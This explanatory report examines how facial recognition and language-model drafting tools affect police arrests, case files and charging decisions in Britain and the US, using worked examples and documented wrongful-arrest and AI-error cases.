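Police can reduce these errors by setting a minimum score. If the software then returned a face in only 5 per cent of the 604 hopeless searches, it would produce about 30 false candidates and 396 real ones, so 7 per cent of the top candidates would be wrong. But the rate differs between racial groups. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that at certain settings the British tests found false positives for 5.5 per cent of black faces, 4.0 per cent of Asian faces and 0.04 per cent of white faces. A high minimum also misses offenders whose camera images are poor. According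 to Wilding (2026), in *The rise of facial recognition policing*, forces that knew about the bias lobbied to keep the looser settings because they wanted more potential matches. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm, which it says can run without significant differences between groups.

### Why a witness may only repeat the match

Asking the barmaid to identify the candidate seems the natural check. In American police photo line-ups, an officer puts the candidate's picture among several others and asks the witness whether she recognises anyone. If she picks him, the police appear to have two pieces of evidence, the machine's match and her identification.

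A face match and a witness who picks the same man from a photo line-up may amount to only one piece of evidence. The software picked the suspect out of millions because he looks like the attacker on film, and the officer then chose the other photographs because they look like the suspect. Even if he is innocent, he is probably the closest likeness to the attacker in the set. The American Civil Liberties Union makes this argument in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026), part of a lawsuit on behalf of a Florida man, Robert Dillon. The complaint counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches, and in more than half of them a witness had picked the wrong person from a line-up.

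Such a witness may add little, as the 1,000 searches show. Without a minimum score, the top candidate was the offender in 396 searches and a lookalike in 604. If witnesses pick the real offender 80 per cent of the time and a close lookalike 60 per cent, they will pick 317 offenders and 362 innocent people. An officer who treats the witness's choice as a separate identification will feel almost certain, but it has raised the chance that the police have the right person only from 40 per cent to 47 per cent.

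### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake documents to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph on one of the fake IDs through software made by Clearview AI. It returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota.

West Fargo's detectives decided they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone, but they shared the lead with Fargo detectives, who wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched the banks' surveillance pictures. Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, admitted the mistake in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). Lipps's public defender, Jay Greenwood, told the radio station KFGO that Fargo police had looked on Facebook to see whether she resembled the woman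 in the video and had done little other checking. Fargo detective Lucas Heck sought a warrant.

Officers arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that she spent more than three months in custody in Tennessee, partly also for unrelated probation violations, before officers took her to North Dakota. There her lawyer produced bank records that supported her account that she was in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. The detective, prosecutors and a judge agreed to dismiss the charges, and she left jail around Christmas Eve. She says in her lawsuit that she had lost her home, car and belongings.

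The software may have made no mistake. If the fraudster had put Lipps's own picture on the fake ID, the match was correct, but it showed only that someone had used her face. Investigators in Fargo failed to establish which picture West Fargo had searched, and they asked a judge for a warrant without finding evidence that Lipps had been in the city. The bank records that helped free her in December already existed in July.

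Fargo contests her claim for $10 million. According to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, the city acknowledged in its answer to the suit that it had no written policy on facial recognition and no in-house training, but denied that investigators had relied on the match alone. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026) reports that by 2 December 2026 the city had asked the judge to dismiss the case. One of her lawyers told Ratanpal (2026), in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, that the police had still not said she had no part in the fraud.

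### Robert Dillon

This account of Dillon's arrest is based on allegations in his lawsuit, not findings. In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's with him in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. An officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, circulated low-resolution pictures in which the man's face was partly in shadow and turned away. A sergeant at the county sheriff's office ran a search and reported a "93% match" to Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away.

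O'Connell telephoned Dillon, who said that he had never visited the town and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Another officer then showed a line-up to the restaurant's manager, but nobody showed the girl any photographs. Although the manager had been busy during the incident, she had described the man as a regular customer. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100 per cent sure.

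O'Connell also asked for records from number-plate cameras, which had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the offence. That alone wouldn't clear him, since he could have travelled some other way. But the manager had described the suspect as a regular customer, which was unlikely for someone who lived 300 miles from the restaurant. The warrant application mentioned the match and the line-up but, according to the complaint, left out the plate search, the phone call, the scar, the distance and the manager's remark. A judge signed it on 1 August 2024. Dillon spent a night in jail and months under prosecution before the charges were dropped.

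Police in Fargo failed to look for independent evidence. The Jacksonville Beach complaint alleges that an officer there found such evidence but withheld it from the one person whose job was to check his reasoning. It also alleges that police did not pursue the customer's orders or earlier visits, which offered further ways to identify him.

### A lead, but how binding is the rule?

Jacksonville Beach already had a written rule against this. Its 2022 order described matches as "strictly investigative leads" but didn't specify how officers had to confirm one. The Fargo Police Department's new policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), is more specific. It forbids officers to arrest anyone or establish probable cause based on a match alone. Officers must record how they confirmed the person's identity, for example through interviews, phone data or bank records, and a supervisor must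 review the case before it goes to a prosecutor.

A policy like this binds officers as employees, but breaking it doesn't by itself make an arrest unlawful. A few places go further. Detroit agreed to require independent evidence before officers seek a warrant, as part of a settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested. According to the ACLU's complaint, Detroit and Indiana forbid an arrest based only on a match and a photo line-up.

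Britain has no statute specifically on police facial recognition, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. The Home Office describes matches from the national database as intelligence, not evidence, and says investigators must always seek corroboration before acting. The binding law is the ordinary test for arrest, which requires reasonable suspicion and necessity.

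Reasonable suspicion doesn't require a probability above one half, so a 40 per cent chance of having the right man might be enough for an arrest. But an officer with a match seldom knows whether the chance is 40 per cent or 4, because nobody knows how likely the offender was to be in the database. It is also hard to see why an arrest is necessary when a phone call or a look at the footage could settle the matter.

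The best evidence on compliance comes from the United States. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) found that 15 of the 23 police departments with detailed enough records had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of these arrests broke the departments' own rules. The newspaper counted departments, not arrests, so its figures don't show how common such arrests are. The figures also cover only departments that keep and release records, and most departments aren't required to report their use of the technology.

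Some officers defend their own comparison of the photographs as the human check. In January 2026, Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, was arrested after software matched him to footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles from his home in Southampton. He offered evidence of work meetings on the day, but spent close to ten hours in custody. Thames Valley Police told Wilding and Booth that the arrest rested on officers' "own visual assessment" after the match. But an officer who compares the same two faces is judging the same resemblance that produced the match. Choudhury says the officers who came to interview him could see he wasn't the suspect.

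An earlier case in Wales is harder to excuse, because the software had ranked a black man only 32nd among the possible matches for a stalking suspect, with a score of 37.3 per cent. The operator still put him forward, and police held him for about 13 hours until his solicitor asked to see the picture. One Pump Court's *Mirren settles unlawful arrest claim against the Chief Constable* reports that South Wales Police accepted his offer to settle in November 2025. There appears to be no public count of such arrests across Britain. The Home Secretary has asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use these searches and whether the safeguards work.

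### Stops without a crime

A face search starts from a crime, with a time and a place, so a wrongly named suspect can show that he was somewhere else. Some American agencies now use software that flags people or vehicles as suspicious before anyone has reported an offence. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, collects reports on these systems by journalists and the ACLU. One system, run by the US Border Patrol, scans records from number-plate cameras and flags vehicles for officers to pull over based on their driving patterns. In September 2025 an officer stopped a woman on a road trip through several states and told her that her driving pattern had come up as suspicious. Laperruque also cites stops in California, Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin.

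Drivers can't easily rebut a suspicion based on an unusual route. Lipps could produce bank records from Tennessee, but no document proves that a route was innocent. Drivers may not learn why officers stopped them. In the cases Laperruque describes, drivers learned the real reason only through their own enquiries or in court.

The software also flags more innocent people for each guilty one than a face search does, because so few drivers are doing anything wrong. Suppose 100 of a million drivers are smuggling, and the software flags 90 of them along with 1 per cent of everyone else. Officers would stop about 10,000 innocent drivers to catch those 90 smugglers. To justify a stop, an officer should be able to name a fact that points to an offence independently of the software's flag. Britain may face the same problem, since Wilding has revealed a police tool there that uses number-plate data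 to identify "suspicious" journeys.

### What the searches have achieved

Face searches help police find dangerous people. The British government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) says South Wales Police used footage from a bus to arrest Craig Walters within 48 hours of his attack on a woman. He received a life sentence. A search also identified Phillip Thompson, who admitted 79 burglaries. After the riots of August 2024, searches helped police identify 127 suspects.

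The figures are even stronger for live facial recognition, in which cameras in a public place compare passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Between January 2024 and September 2025, it led to more than 1,300 arrests in London of people wanted for crimes including rape, robbery and domestic abuse. POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct.

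Police start from a much better position with a live system than when they search for the man outside the pub. The watchlist is far shorter than the national database, and the police already have a reason to look for everyone on it. The match only has to establish who someone is, which an officer can check on the spot by asking for identification. A live system's success is therefore weak evidence of how often a search of 19 million photographs names the wrong person.

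The official examples also overrepresent the most serious crimes. Wilding's analysis of arrests that police had announced or disclosed suggests that theft is the most common offence. Arrests for theft still have value, especially to the victims, but arrest totals don't show how many of the people arrested the police would have found anyway, or how many innocent people they questioned after a retrospective search.

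### What the officer should find out first

Back in Owen's town, the search returns a man with an address two streets from the pub. Before relying on the match, the officer should know which frame the operator searched, how clear it was, where the man ranked on the list of matches and who else was on it. The officer then needs evidence that connects him to the punch and doesn't depend on his face.

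The candidate's first name could be surprisingly strong evidence. The barmaid said "Ryan" before anyone ran a search. Suppose she remembered the name correctly and one man in 200 in the database has it. Of the 604 lookalikes in the earlier example, only about three would be called Ryan, while all 396 of the real attackers would be. If the candidate is called Ryan, the chance that he is the right man rises from 40 per cent to about 99 per cent. If the officer had shown her his photograph instead, it might have risen only to 47 per cent.

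She could still have the name wrong, so the officer should look for a card payment at the bar that evening or a regular who knows the man and saw him there, and look just as hard for evidence that would rule him out, such as a tattoo that doesn't appear on the film or a shift at work that night. If the case needs a warrant, the application should include the evidence found both for and against him.

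Police can't always wait for all this. If a violent man may attack again tonight, they may have to act on less, and the law on arrest allows for that. When the injury is a split lip outside a pub, they can usually wait a day for the bar's card records. If the officer still needs to speak to Ryan, a voluntary interview may be enough. Any officer who goes to his door should bring the picture from the shop's camera and compare it with his face before deciding whether to arrest him.

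## What happens to a decision when AI writes the case file?

The bar's card records put Ryan in the pub that evening, and he agrees to a voluntary interview. He admits hitting Owen but says Owen attacked him first. The shop's camera footage doesn't show whether that's true, because a passing van hid both men until a moment before the punch. Suppose Owen's tooth turns out to be cracked after all. The offence may then be assault causing actual bodily harm, in which case a prosecutor would decide whether to charge Ryan.

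The prosecutor will decide mainly from the case file. If a language model wrote part of it, she still makes the charging decision and applies the same test, but she applies it to evidence that the model has put into words, and in a case this close the choice of a few words can affect her decision.

### How a few words can change a charge

Calder and colleagues list 15 policing tasks in England and Wales that language models could do within about five years, along with 17 risks and 42 examples of how those risks could affect a case. The tasks include turning an interview transcript into a witness statement and writing the report that summarises a case before the charging decision. They inferred most of the examples from how the models and the courts work, so the examples show what could go wrong but not how often.

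One of the few examples from real use comes from Hertfordshire's trial, where the software wrote in a witness statement that "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", although nobody had described the woman in the interview. A similar invention could do more damage in Owen's case. Suppose the barmaid told the officer that she heard shouting, looked up and saw Ryan hit Owen. The draft adds that Owen was standing with his arms at his sides. The detail reads like ordinary scene-setting, and she signs the statement. The prosecutor now has an independent witness against Ryan's claim of self-defence, which may be enough for a charge.

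Calder and colleagues argue that even if the sentence is deleted in time, the police should still list the earlier draft as unused material, which they hold but don't rely on. The defence could then use the draft to suggest that the barmaid had changed her story.

Calder and colleagues warn that the safeguards that stop language models producing offensive text could also remove swearing from a transcript, translation or summary. If the draft leaves out the barmaid's account of Owen swearing at Ryan and challenging him to a fight, Ryan loses some of his best evidence. If it leaves out an obscene threat by Ryan, the prosecutor loses evidence that Ryan was the aggressor and may decide that a court would probably acquit him.

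A change of wording is harder to notice, because nothing seems to be missing. In his interview Ryan says, "He came at me, so I hit him." The summary reports that Owen approached Ryan, who then hit him. Replacing "came at me" with "approached" weakens Ryan's claim of self-defence, which makes a charge more likely. Rewording could also work in Ryan's favour. If Owen's "he just smacked me" becomes "an altercation took place, during which he punched me", an unprovoked attack sounds more like a fight between two willing men.

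Errors like these can also spread. If one tool writes the barmaid's statement and another summarises it, the invented sentence may appear in both documents, and a prosecutor could mistake the repetition for confirmation. If Ryan pleads guilty, the court may sentence him on the basis of that summary. Calder and colleagues cite official figures showing that 73 per cent of magistrates' court cases and 61 per cent of Crown Court cases end in a guilty plea. Those cases have no trial at which a witness's evidence might expose the mistake.

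Officers make all these mistakes without software, especially when they write up an interview at the end of a long shift. But one officer's bad habits affect only that officer's cases, while a flaw in a drafting tool used by every force would affect cases across the country. Calder and colleagues note that a model might also make the statements of several officers who attended the same incident nearly identical, which would help a defence lawyer suggest collusion.

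### What police in England and Wales are building

The police plan to introduce a national AI tool to prepare and quality-check case files. Pilots are due to begin in 2026 and a national rollout in 2027, according to *New AI centre to free up frontline time* (2026) by the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which brings together the leaders of the 43 forces. The tool is one of the first projects of PoliceAI, a centre the police launched in June 2026 to test AI tools and supply them to all those forces. PoliceAI has about 50 staff and £75 million of Home Office funding over three years.

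Using AI to prepare a case file carries different risks from using it to check one. If a checking tool warns that a dentist's report is missing, the officer can confirm that by looking. Such checks are needed because the CPS rejects some police files at triage, its first look at what the police have sent. The *Joint Case Building Inspection Report* (2025), by the inspectorates for prosecutors (HMCPSI) and police (HMICFRS), examines the reasons. A tool that prepares the file writes text that the prosecutor will treat as an account of the evidence, and that text can contain false statements even when the file is complete.

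South Yorkshire Police has built a prototype that does some of both, with money from the Police STAR Fund for 2024/25. The force worked with the software company Fuzzy Labs, Microsoft and Sheffield Hallam University. They built the tool around the force's records software and used open-source language models, which could run inside police systems without sending sensitive data to an outside company. The prototype could summarise a case, identify the people in it and their roles, build a timeline, point out inconsistencies between interviews and other documents, and compare the evidence with the points the prosecution must prove.

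The published results are limited to that list of abilities, with no measured times or error rates. South Yorkshire estimates that, with further development, the tool could halve the time officers spend preparing files. The force was working with another force to try the tool on a different records system.

A tool that compares the evidence with the points to prove does more than draft, because the comparison amounts to an early assessment of whether the case is strong enough. An officer who reads that nothing in the file answers Ryan's claim of self-defence might look for another witness or give up. Police can close a case for lack of evidence without sending it to a prosecutor, so a tool meant to improve case files could become a way of screening cases, and nobody outside the force would see its assessment.

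The other large project concerns disclosure, the process by which the prosecution gives the defence unused material that might help it. The Home Office says officers currently process every potentially relevant file by hand and write a summary of it. A planned law would let software identify and sort this material, and PoliceAI will pilot tools that write the summaries. The UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* promises trials in up to ten forces during 2026–27, independent tests of AI models for accuracy and bias, and a public register of the tools that police use.

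The same release describes a kidnapping case in which AI reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours, leading to an early guilty plea. One person would have needed a hundred eight-hour shifts to watch it all. A search like this may miss something, but Calder and colleagues point out that finding some relevant frames is better than finding none because nobody had time to look. Investigators can also watch whatever the software finds.

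A written summary is riskier because people may read it in place of the original. Suppose Owen's phone contains a long conversation with a friend about his tooth, in which he also says he should have kept his hands to himself. Software might summarise it as "messages about injury and dental treatment". That is accurate, but it gives neither the prosecutor nor Ryan's solicitor a reason to open the messages.

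### The hours that police hope to save

The main argument for these tools is that they could save time. The Home Office cites an estimate by the Policing Productivity Review that officers spent about 532,000 hours in 2022/23 on disclosure and case files for cases the CPS then decided should go no further. The work also causes harmful delays. Owen may lose patience and withdraw his support, and Ryan may spend months not knowing whether he will face a trial.

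The Home Office expects PoliceAI to free 6 million hours a year by 2028, which it equates to 3,000 extra officers. At that rate of 2,000 hours per officer, the 532,000 hours equal 266 officers, or about six for each force. That is worth having, but more than nine-tenths of the expected saving would have to come from elsewhere.

Some of the work done in those 532,000 hours may have been useful because it established that a suspect should not face a charge. A drafting tool would have helped officers produce the unsuccessful files faster, but an early warning that the evidence was too weak might have saved them from building some of those files at all. If files become very quick to write, police may also send more weak ones to prosecutors, who still have to read them.

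### The football match that never took place

The best-documented failure so far involved a decision about football supporters, not a criminal charge. Before Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham in November 2025, West Midlands Police sent the city's Safety Advisory Group a report on the risks posed by Maccabi's supporters. The report referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. Microsoft Copilot had generated the false reference. The group then decided that Maccabi supporters could not attend.

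Henrys reports in *Police officer being investigated ‘for using AI to create evidential material’* that the Chief Inspector of Constabulary found eight inaccuracies in the police report, which also overstated the supporters' role in the 2024 disorder in Amsterdam. The ban therefore can't be blamed on Copilot alone. Anyone who had checked West Ham's past fixtures would have found that the match didn't exist.

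The force also struggled to trace the mistake. Calder and colleagues quote a January 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee in which the chief constable, Craig Guildford, wrote that the false result came from Copilot and that the force had previously thought it came only from Google. He announced his retirement that month, after the Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in him. If a chief constable could be wrong about which software produced a claim in his own force's report, a prosecutor reading a case file would have little chance of knowing.

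### Two investigations in Derbyshire

Derbyshire Constabulary, in the English Midlands, is the subject of two separate investigations into detectives' use of AI. The allegations in both are unproven.

The criminal investigation became public in June 2026. According to the force's statement in Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026), an officer is alleged to have perverted the course of justice by using AI "to create evidential material in a number of cases". Irish Legal News' *Police officer suspended after allegedly using AI to bias evidence* cites unnamed sources who claim that he had a chatbot prepare victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors, and prompted it to maximise the statements' impact and produce material likely to support a charge. The CPS has contacted defence lawyers and courts about the affected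 cases, which include rape convictions now under review.

If those claims are true, the software may have worked as its user wanted. A test of how often it invented facts would miss the problem, because a summary can mislead a prosecutor through its emphasis even if every statement in it is true. The officer's typed instructions would be the best evidence of what happened, but a prosecutor who receives only the finished summary doesn't see them.

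The misconduct investigation concerns a different detective. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, began it in August 2026 after the force referred the matter in June. According to the IOPC (2026), the officer allegedly used AI to create policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions, and also allegedly entered sensitive case data. Derbyshire had allowed officers to use Copilot since May 2025 to draft reports and summarise information, provided they entered no operational, sensitive or personal data.

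HuffPost Greece's *Βρετανία*, which relays Financial Times reporting, identifies the officer as a detective chief inspector and the documents as decision logs. Investigators record in these logs why they took each step, and defence lawyers can examine them. Suppose a detective decided on instinct not to look for a second witness and then asked a chatbot for a justification. The log would contain a sensible reason that had played no part in the decision. If a court later asked why nobody had looked for the witness, it would be weighing the chatbot's argument as if it were the detective's.

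Neither investigation had a public outcome by early December 2026. In late August the criminal inquiry was continuing and nobody had been charged. In October the IOPC said it was running two independent investigations into alleged gross misconduct involving AI, and warned that unclear policies could lead officers to commit misconduct unknowingly. Derbyshire has not given up on AI. Bisknell (2026), in *Derbyshire Policing boss warns of the “global threat” from AI*, reports that the county's policing boss said the force, which is short of money, had no choice but to use AI to meet demand.

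### The pause, and a prosecutor's imaginary case

Alex Murray, PoliceAI's interim director, intervened in the month the centre opened. Rzeczpospolita's *Brytyjski wymiar sprawiedliwości zmaga się z nowym problemem. Chodzi o AI*, a Polish account of the Financial Times's reporting, states that he told "some" forces to stop using AI to turn interview records into statements because he was unsure how accurate it was. The instruction seems to have been narrower than the halt across England and Wales that some headlines described. Murray suggested that the lists of material for disclosure raised similar concerns, but said he knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because police had misused AI.

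The pause covers much the same work as PoliceAI's own case-file tool, but Murray's concern was that forces had begun using commercial products before anyone had properly assessed them. In IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*, he says that technology in criminal justice must be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt". That is the standard for convicting a defendant, and it is hard to turn into a test for software. Before PoliceAI can apply it, somebody has to decide which errors count and how many are tolerable, for instance one serious error in every thousand statements.

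In July 2026 the Court of Appeal overturned a ruling that had stopped a rape trial over the complainant's use of AI to prepare for court. According to the Law Gazette, the judges thought the case was unlikely to be isolated and called on police chiefs, prosecutors and the committee that writes criminal court rules to regulate the use of AI in criminal proceedings.

Prosecutors' own documents can go wrong in the same way. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) describes a High Court judgment about a boy whom the CPS was prosecuting over an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue the prosecution, and her written reasons referred three times to a court decision, R v J, that does not exist. A Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later, and the mistake was discovered only in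 October, when the boy's lawyers received the written record.

The prosecutor said she had meant a different case, from 2009. The judges called her explanation unsatisfactory but held that the error made no difference to the boy's challenge. They made no finding about AI. The Guardian reported that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search, and the CPS attributed the error to online legal research.

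### Reading a draft and checking it

Language models are very good at producing text that makes sense, so a reader can infer little about a draft's accuracy from its fluency. R v J looks like a real citation and West Ham against Maccabi Tel Aviv sounds like a real match, so a reader who asks only whether a document makes sense will accept both. In Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026), the computer scientist Simon Thorne argues that reading the output and finding it reasonable is not the same safeguard as comparing it with the underlying evidence. He adds that asking the model where a claim came from doesn't solve this, because it may generate the explanation too.

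Comparing a draft with the evidence takes time. Suppose the officer interviewed Owen for 40 minutes and would need 45 to write his statement by hand. If software drafts it in one minute and the officer reads it in five, that saves 39 minutes. If the officer checks the draft while playing the whole recording, it saves only four. Thorne accepts this loss as necessary when the document could affect someone's liberty.

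A tool could shorten the check by linking each sentence to the moment in the recording that supports it. An officer who looked for the source of "arms at his sides" would find none, and could compare "approached" with "came at me" in a few seconds. But links don't reveal omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. Somebody would have to replay the recording or remember what the barmaid said to discover that the draft has dropped Owen's challenge to a fight. She can read her statement before signing it, but she too may not notice that one remark is missing.

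Officers also need to know what a good statement contains. In a November 2026 report on the Metropolitan Police, London Assembly member Marina Ahmad warned that recruits who leave routine work to AI may never learn to recognise its errors. According to LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'*, she recommended that new officers keep doing some of this work by hand.

### What trials have found about time and quality

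Hertfordshire's trial of AI witness statements is the closest British evidence. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) found that the tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. The tool also added work later, because the force had to disclose every version of the transcript and statement that officers produced. The evaluation did not compare human and AI statements based on the same interviews, so it can't show precisely how much of the difference was due to the software.

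Better evidence comes from the United States, where police reports play a similar part in charging and some states have begun to regulate AI-written ones. The best-known product is Draft One, made by Axon, which also sells body-worn cameras. It turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report for the officer to correct and complete. *No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of Draft One with 85 patrol officers in a medium-sized police department. Officers with the software did not write reports faster than those without it.

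Many of them still felt faster. In Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*, Barter suggested that this is because using the tool involves "a lot less thinking", which can feel like saving time. That may be a real benefit to a tired officer, but it is worrying in a police report, because officers may notice that something doesn't fit while recalling an incident to write it down.

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, reached a similar conclusion about time after a three-month trial and decided not to keep Draft One. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reports that reviewing the drafts took up some of the time officers saved by not writing them. The software also worked only from sound, so it missed anything officers saw but didn't say aloud. In Owen's case, it would have recorded what the barmaid said about the punch, but not the cut on his lip.

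Axon disputes that Draft One saves no time. It told Proof News that the tool had saved officers 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports in its first year, or 22 minutes each, based on the experience of many agencies. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), a study of another system by its developers, gives a similar saving of 21.93 minutes per report, or about 42 per cent of the usual writing time, but that number came from the officers' own estimates. Such estimates are weak evidence, because officers in the randomised trial felt they were working faster when they were not.

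Newer models may well do better than the 2024 version of Draft One. They should make fewer mistakes for officers to correct, and software that can interpret video could describe the cut lip. But officers would still have to check each draft against a recording of the same length. If forces later report much larger time savings, it will matter whether officers were still checking the drafts.

The evidence on report quality is mixed. The developers of the second system had experts compare 113 pairs of reports without knowing which had involved AI. The AI-assisted reports scored significantly higher on two of six measures, including terminology, where they averaged 4.20 out of 5, against 3.97 for the other reports. The differences on the other four measures were too small to rule out chance. The ACLU cites research in which police managers gave AI-assisted reports lower ratings.

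Ratings like these can leave open the most important question, which is whether the narrative is accurate and complete. In Axon's *Draft One Double Blind Study*, 24 outside experts rated ten narratives each. An expert who has only the narrative can judge whether it is clear and well organised, but can't tell whether the software invented a sentence or left out a threat. Someone has to compare the narrative with the recording to find that out, and police don't always do this before they adopt a tool. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a paper on AI analysis of police video, describes software for analysing body-camera audio that two American departments used routinely although nobody had assessed its accuracy.

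## Could a machine decide whether to charge someone?

Once Ryan's file is complete, someone has to decide whether to charge him. That decision combines several tasks, and software is much better at some of them than at others. The tasks are easier to tell apart in a simpler case, where hardly anyone disputes what happened.

In the same town, a woman called Leanne scans four items at a supermarket's self-service till and puts six more, worth £19, straight into her bag. Colin, a security guard, stops her at the door. According to his statement, she tells him that her son hasn't eaten since yesterday and that she was going to come back and pay on Friday. A camera above the till filmed her. She had a caution for shoplifting last year. Under the new charging guidance, a police officer may well decide whether to charge her.

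### What the file proves

Under the Theft Act 1968, the prosecution must prove that Leanne took property belonging to someone else, that she intended to keep it for good, and that she was dishonest. The footage shows her taking the food. Her plan to pay on Friday doesn't affect whether she meant to keep it, because her son was going to eat the food. The plan might help her a little on dishonesty. A court would ask what she believed, and then whether ordinary decent people would call her conduct dishonest. If she says in interview that she forgot to scan the six items, she has a better defence.

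Language models are well suited to matching facts to the elements of an offence. A model can list each element beside the evidence for it, with a file reference, and show how much the case for dishonesty depends on Leanne's remark to Colin. An officer can then check every entry. A statistical model like Kent's can't match facts to elements, because it would record that the file contains CCTV but not what the CCTV shows.

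The next task is to judge whether a court could hear the evidence and would believe it. Leanne's solicitor may argue that the court should exclude her remark because Colin questioned her without warning her that she needn't answer. A language model can find the relevant rule, raise the problem, and compare Colin's statement with the footage. But if the file doesn't show whether he wrote the remark down at once or remembered it a week later, somebody has to ask him.

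Humans have less of an advantage in judging a witness's credibility at the charging stage than in a courtroom, because prosecutors seldom meet a witness before charging. They read the statement, look for contradictions and ask the police for more information, and software could help with all of these tasks.

### Why a forecast isn't the charging test

A developer could train a statistical model on the outcomes of thousands of past shoplifting cases to estimate the chance of conviction in a new one. Even if its estimates were accurate, they might not settle whether there is a realistic prospect of conviction, although that test sounds like a request for a forecast.

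Suppose that in 100 past prosecutions like Leanne's, 85 defendants pleaded guilty and 15 went to trial, where courts convicted 6. The conviction rate is 91 per cent, and a model trained on these cases would give Leanne roughly that figure. But if she denies dishonesty, her case should be compared with the contested ones, where the rate was 40 per cent, which would be below the standard for a charge. Even 40 per cent isn't quite the right number, because people with a good defence are more likely to go to trial. The 91 per cent mostly measures how often people plead guilty, which can depend on whether they had a lawyer or wanted the case over quickly.

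The records also leave out every case that prosecutors dropped, since no court ruled on those. If prosecutors have tended to drop cases that depend on one guard's word, the model has few such cases to learn from, and those are probably the strongest ones.

Leanne also has a caution on her record. People with a record may well be more likely to be convicted, so a statistical model would probably raise her score because of it. But a court may hear about the caution only if the rules on evidence of bad character allow it, and a prosecutor has to judge the case on the evidence that the court could hear.

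English law rejects pure prediction for another reason. In *R (B) v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2009), prosecutors had dropped a case against a man accused of biting off part of another man's ear, because the victim had a history of mental illness and they doubted a jury would believe him. The High Court held the decision irrational. It contrasted a "bookmaker's approach", which predicts the result from similar cases, with an assessment of the evidence on its merits. The charging test refers to an objective and impartial court, so a prosecutor shouldn't drop a sound case because juries have often disbelieved people like the victim, which is what a model trained on real verdicts would learn to do.

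A language model doesn't have to work from past verdicts in this way. Someone can give it the charging test and ask it to reason from the evidence in the file. Its answer is hard to check, because the case may never reach a verdict, and any verdict would come from a particular court on a particular day.

### Which charge, and whether to bring one

Suppose that Leanne pushed Colin's arm away to get through the door. This could be robbery if she used force in order to steal, and robbery carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Prosecutors could also charge theft and battery, or theft alone. Under the Code for Crown Prosecutors, they should choose charges that reflect the seriousness of the offending, give the court adequate sentencing powers and keep the case clear. They must not add charges to pressure a defendant into pleading guilty to some of them.

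A language model can list these options and explain what each would require the prosecution to prove. If it is told only to find every offence that fits the facts, it may well put robbery at the top. A model trained on past charges would tend to repeat local habits, including any habit of overcharging. In either case, someone has to decide what the charge is meant to achieve, which the evidence doesn't settle.

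The last task is to weigh the public interest. The caution counts in favour of prosecution, because Leanne has already had one chance. The low value of the food, her reason for taking it and the effect on her son count against prosecution. A language model can find all of these factors and write a persuasive case for either side. It can also suggest checking whether the family has had help from a food bank or whether the boy is at risk.

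The Code gives the factors no fixed weights, so there is no correct answer to check the model's conclusion against. "Accurate" can mean only that the model agrees with prosecutors, who may disagree with each other. If every force used the same model, its way of weighing poverty against a previous caution would become national policy without debate or announcement. Even if a machine could predict what prosecutors would do, that would not settle whether the decision should also leave room for mercy.

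### Durham's forecast of reoffending

The best-documented British use of a statistical model in a decision close to charging was in County Durham, in north-east England. Durham Constabulary and the University of Cambridge built the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to forecast whether people in police custody would offend again. It didn't assess whether they had committed the offence they were arrested for. Custody officers used it to help decide whom to offer Checkpoint, a programme that helped people with problems such as addiction or homelessness and let those who completed it avoid prosecution. People were eligible if HART forecast a moderate risk of reoffending.

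Urwin's (2016) thesis, *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, describes how the tool worked and tests it. She was the force's head of criminal justice and led the project, but she reports the full results, including the unflattering ones.

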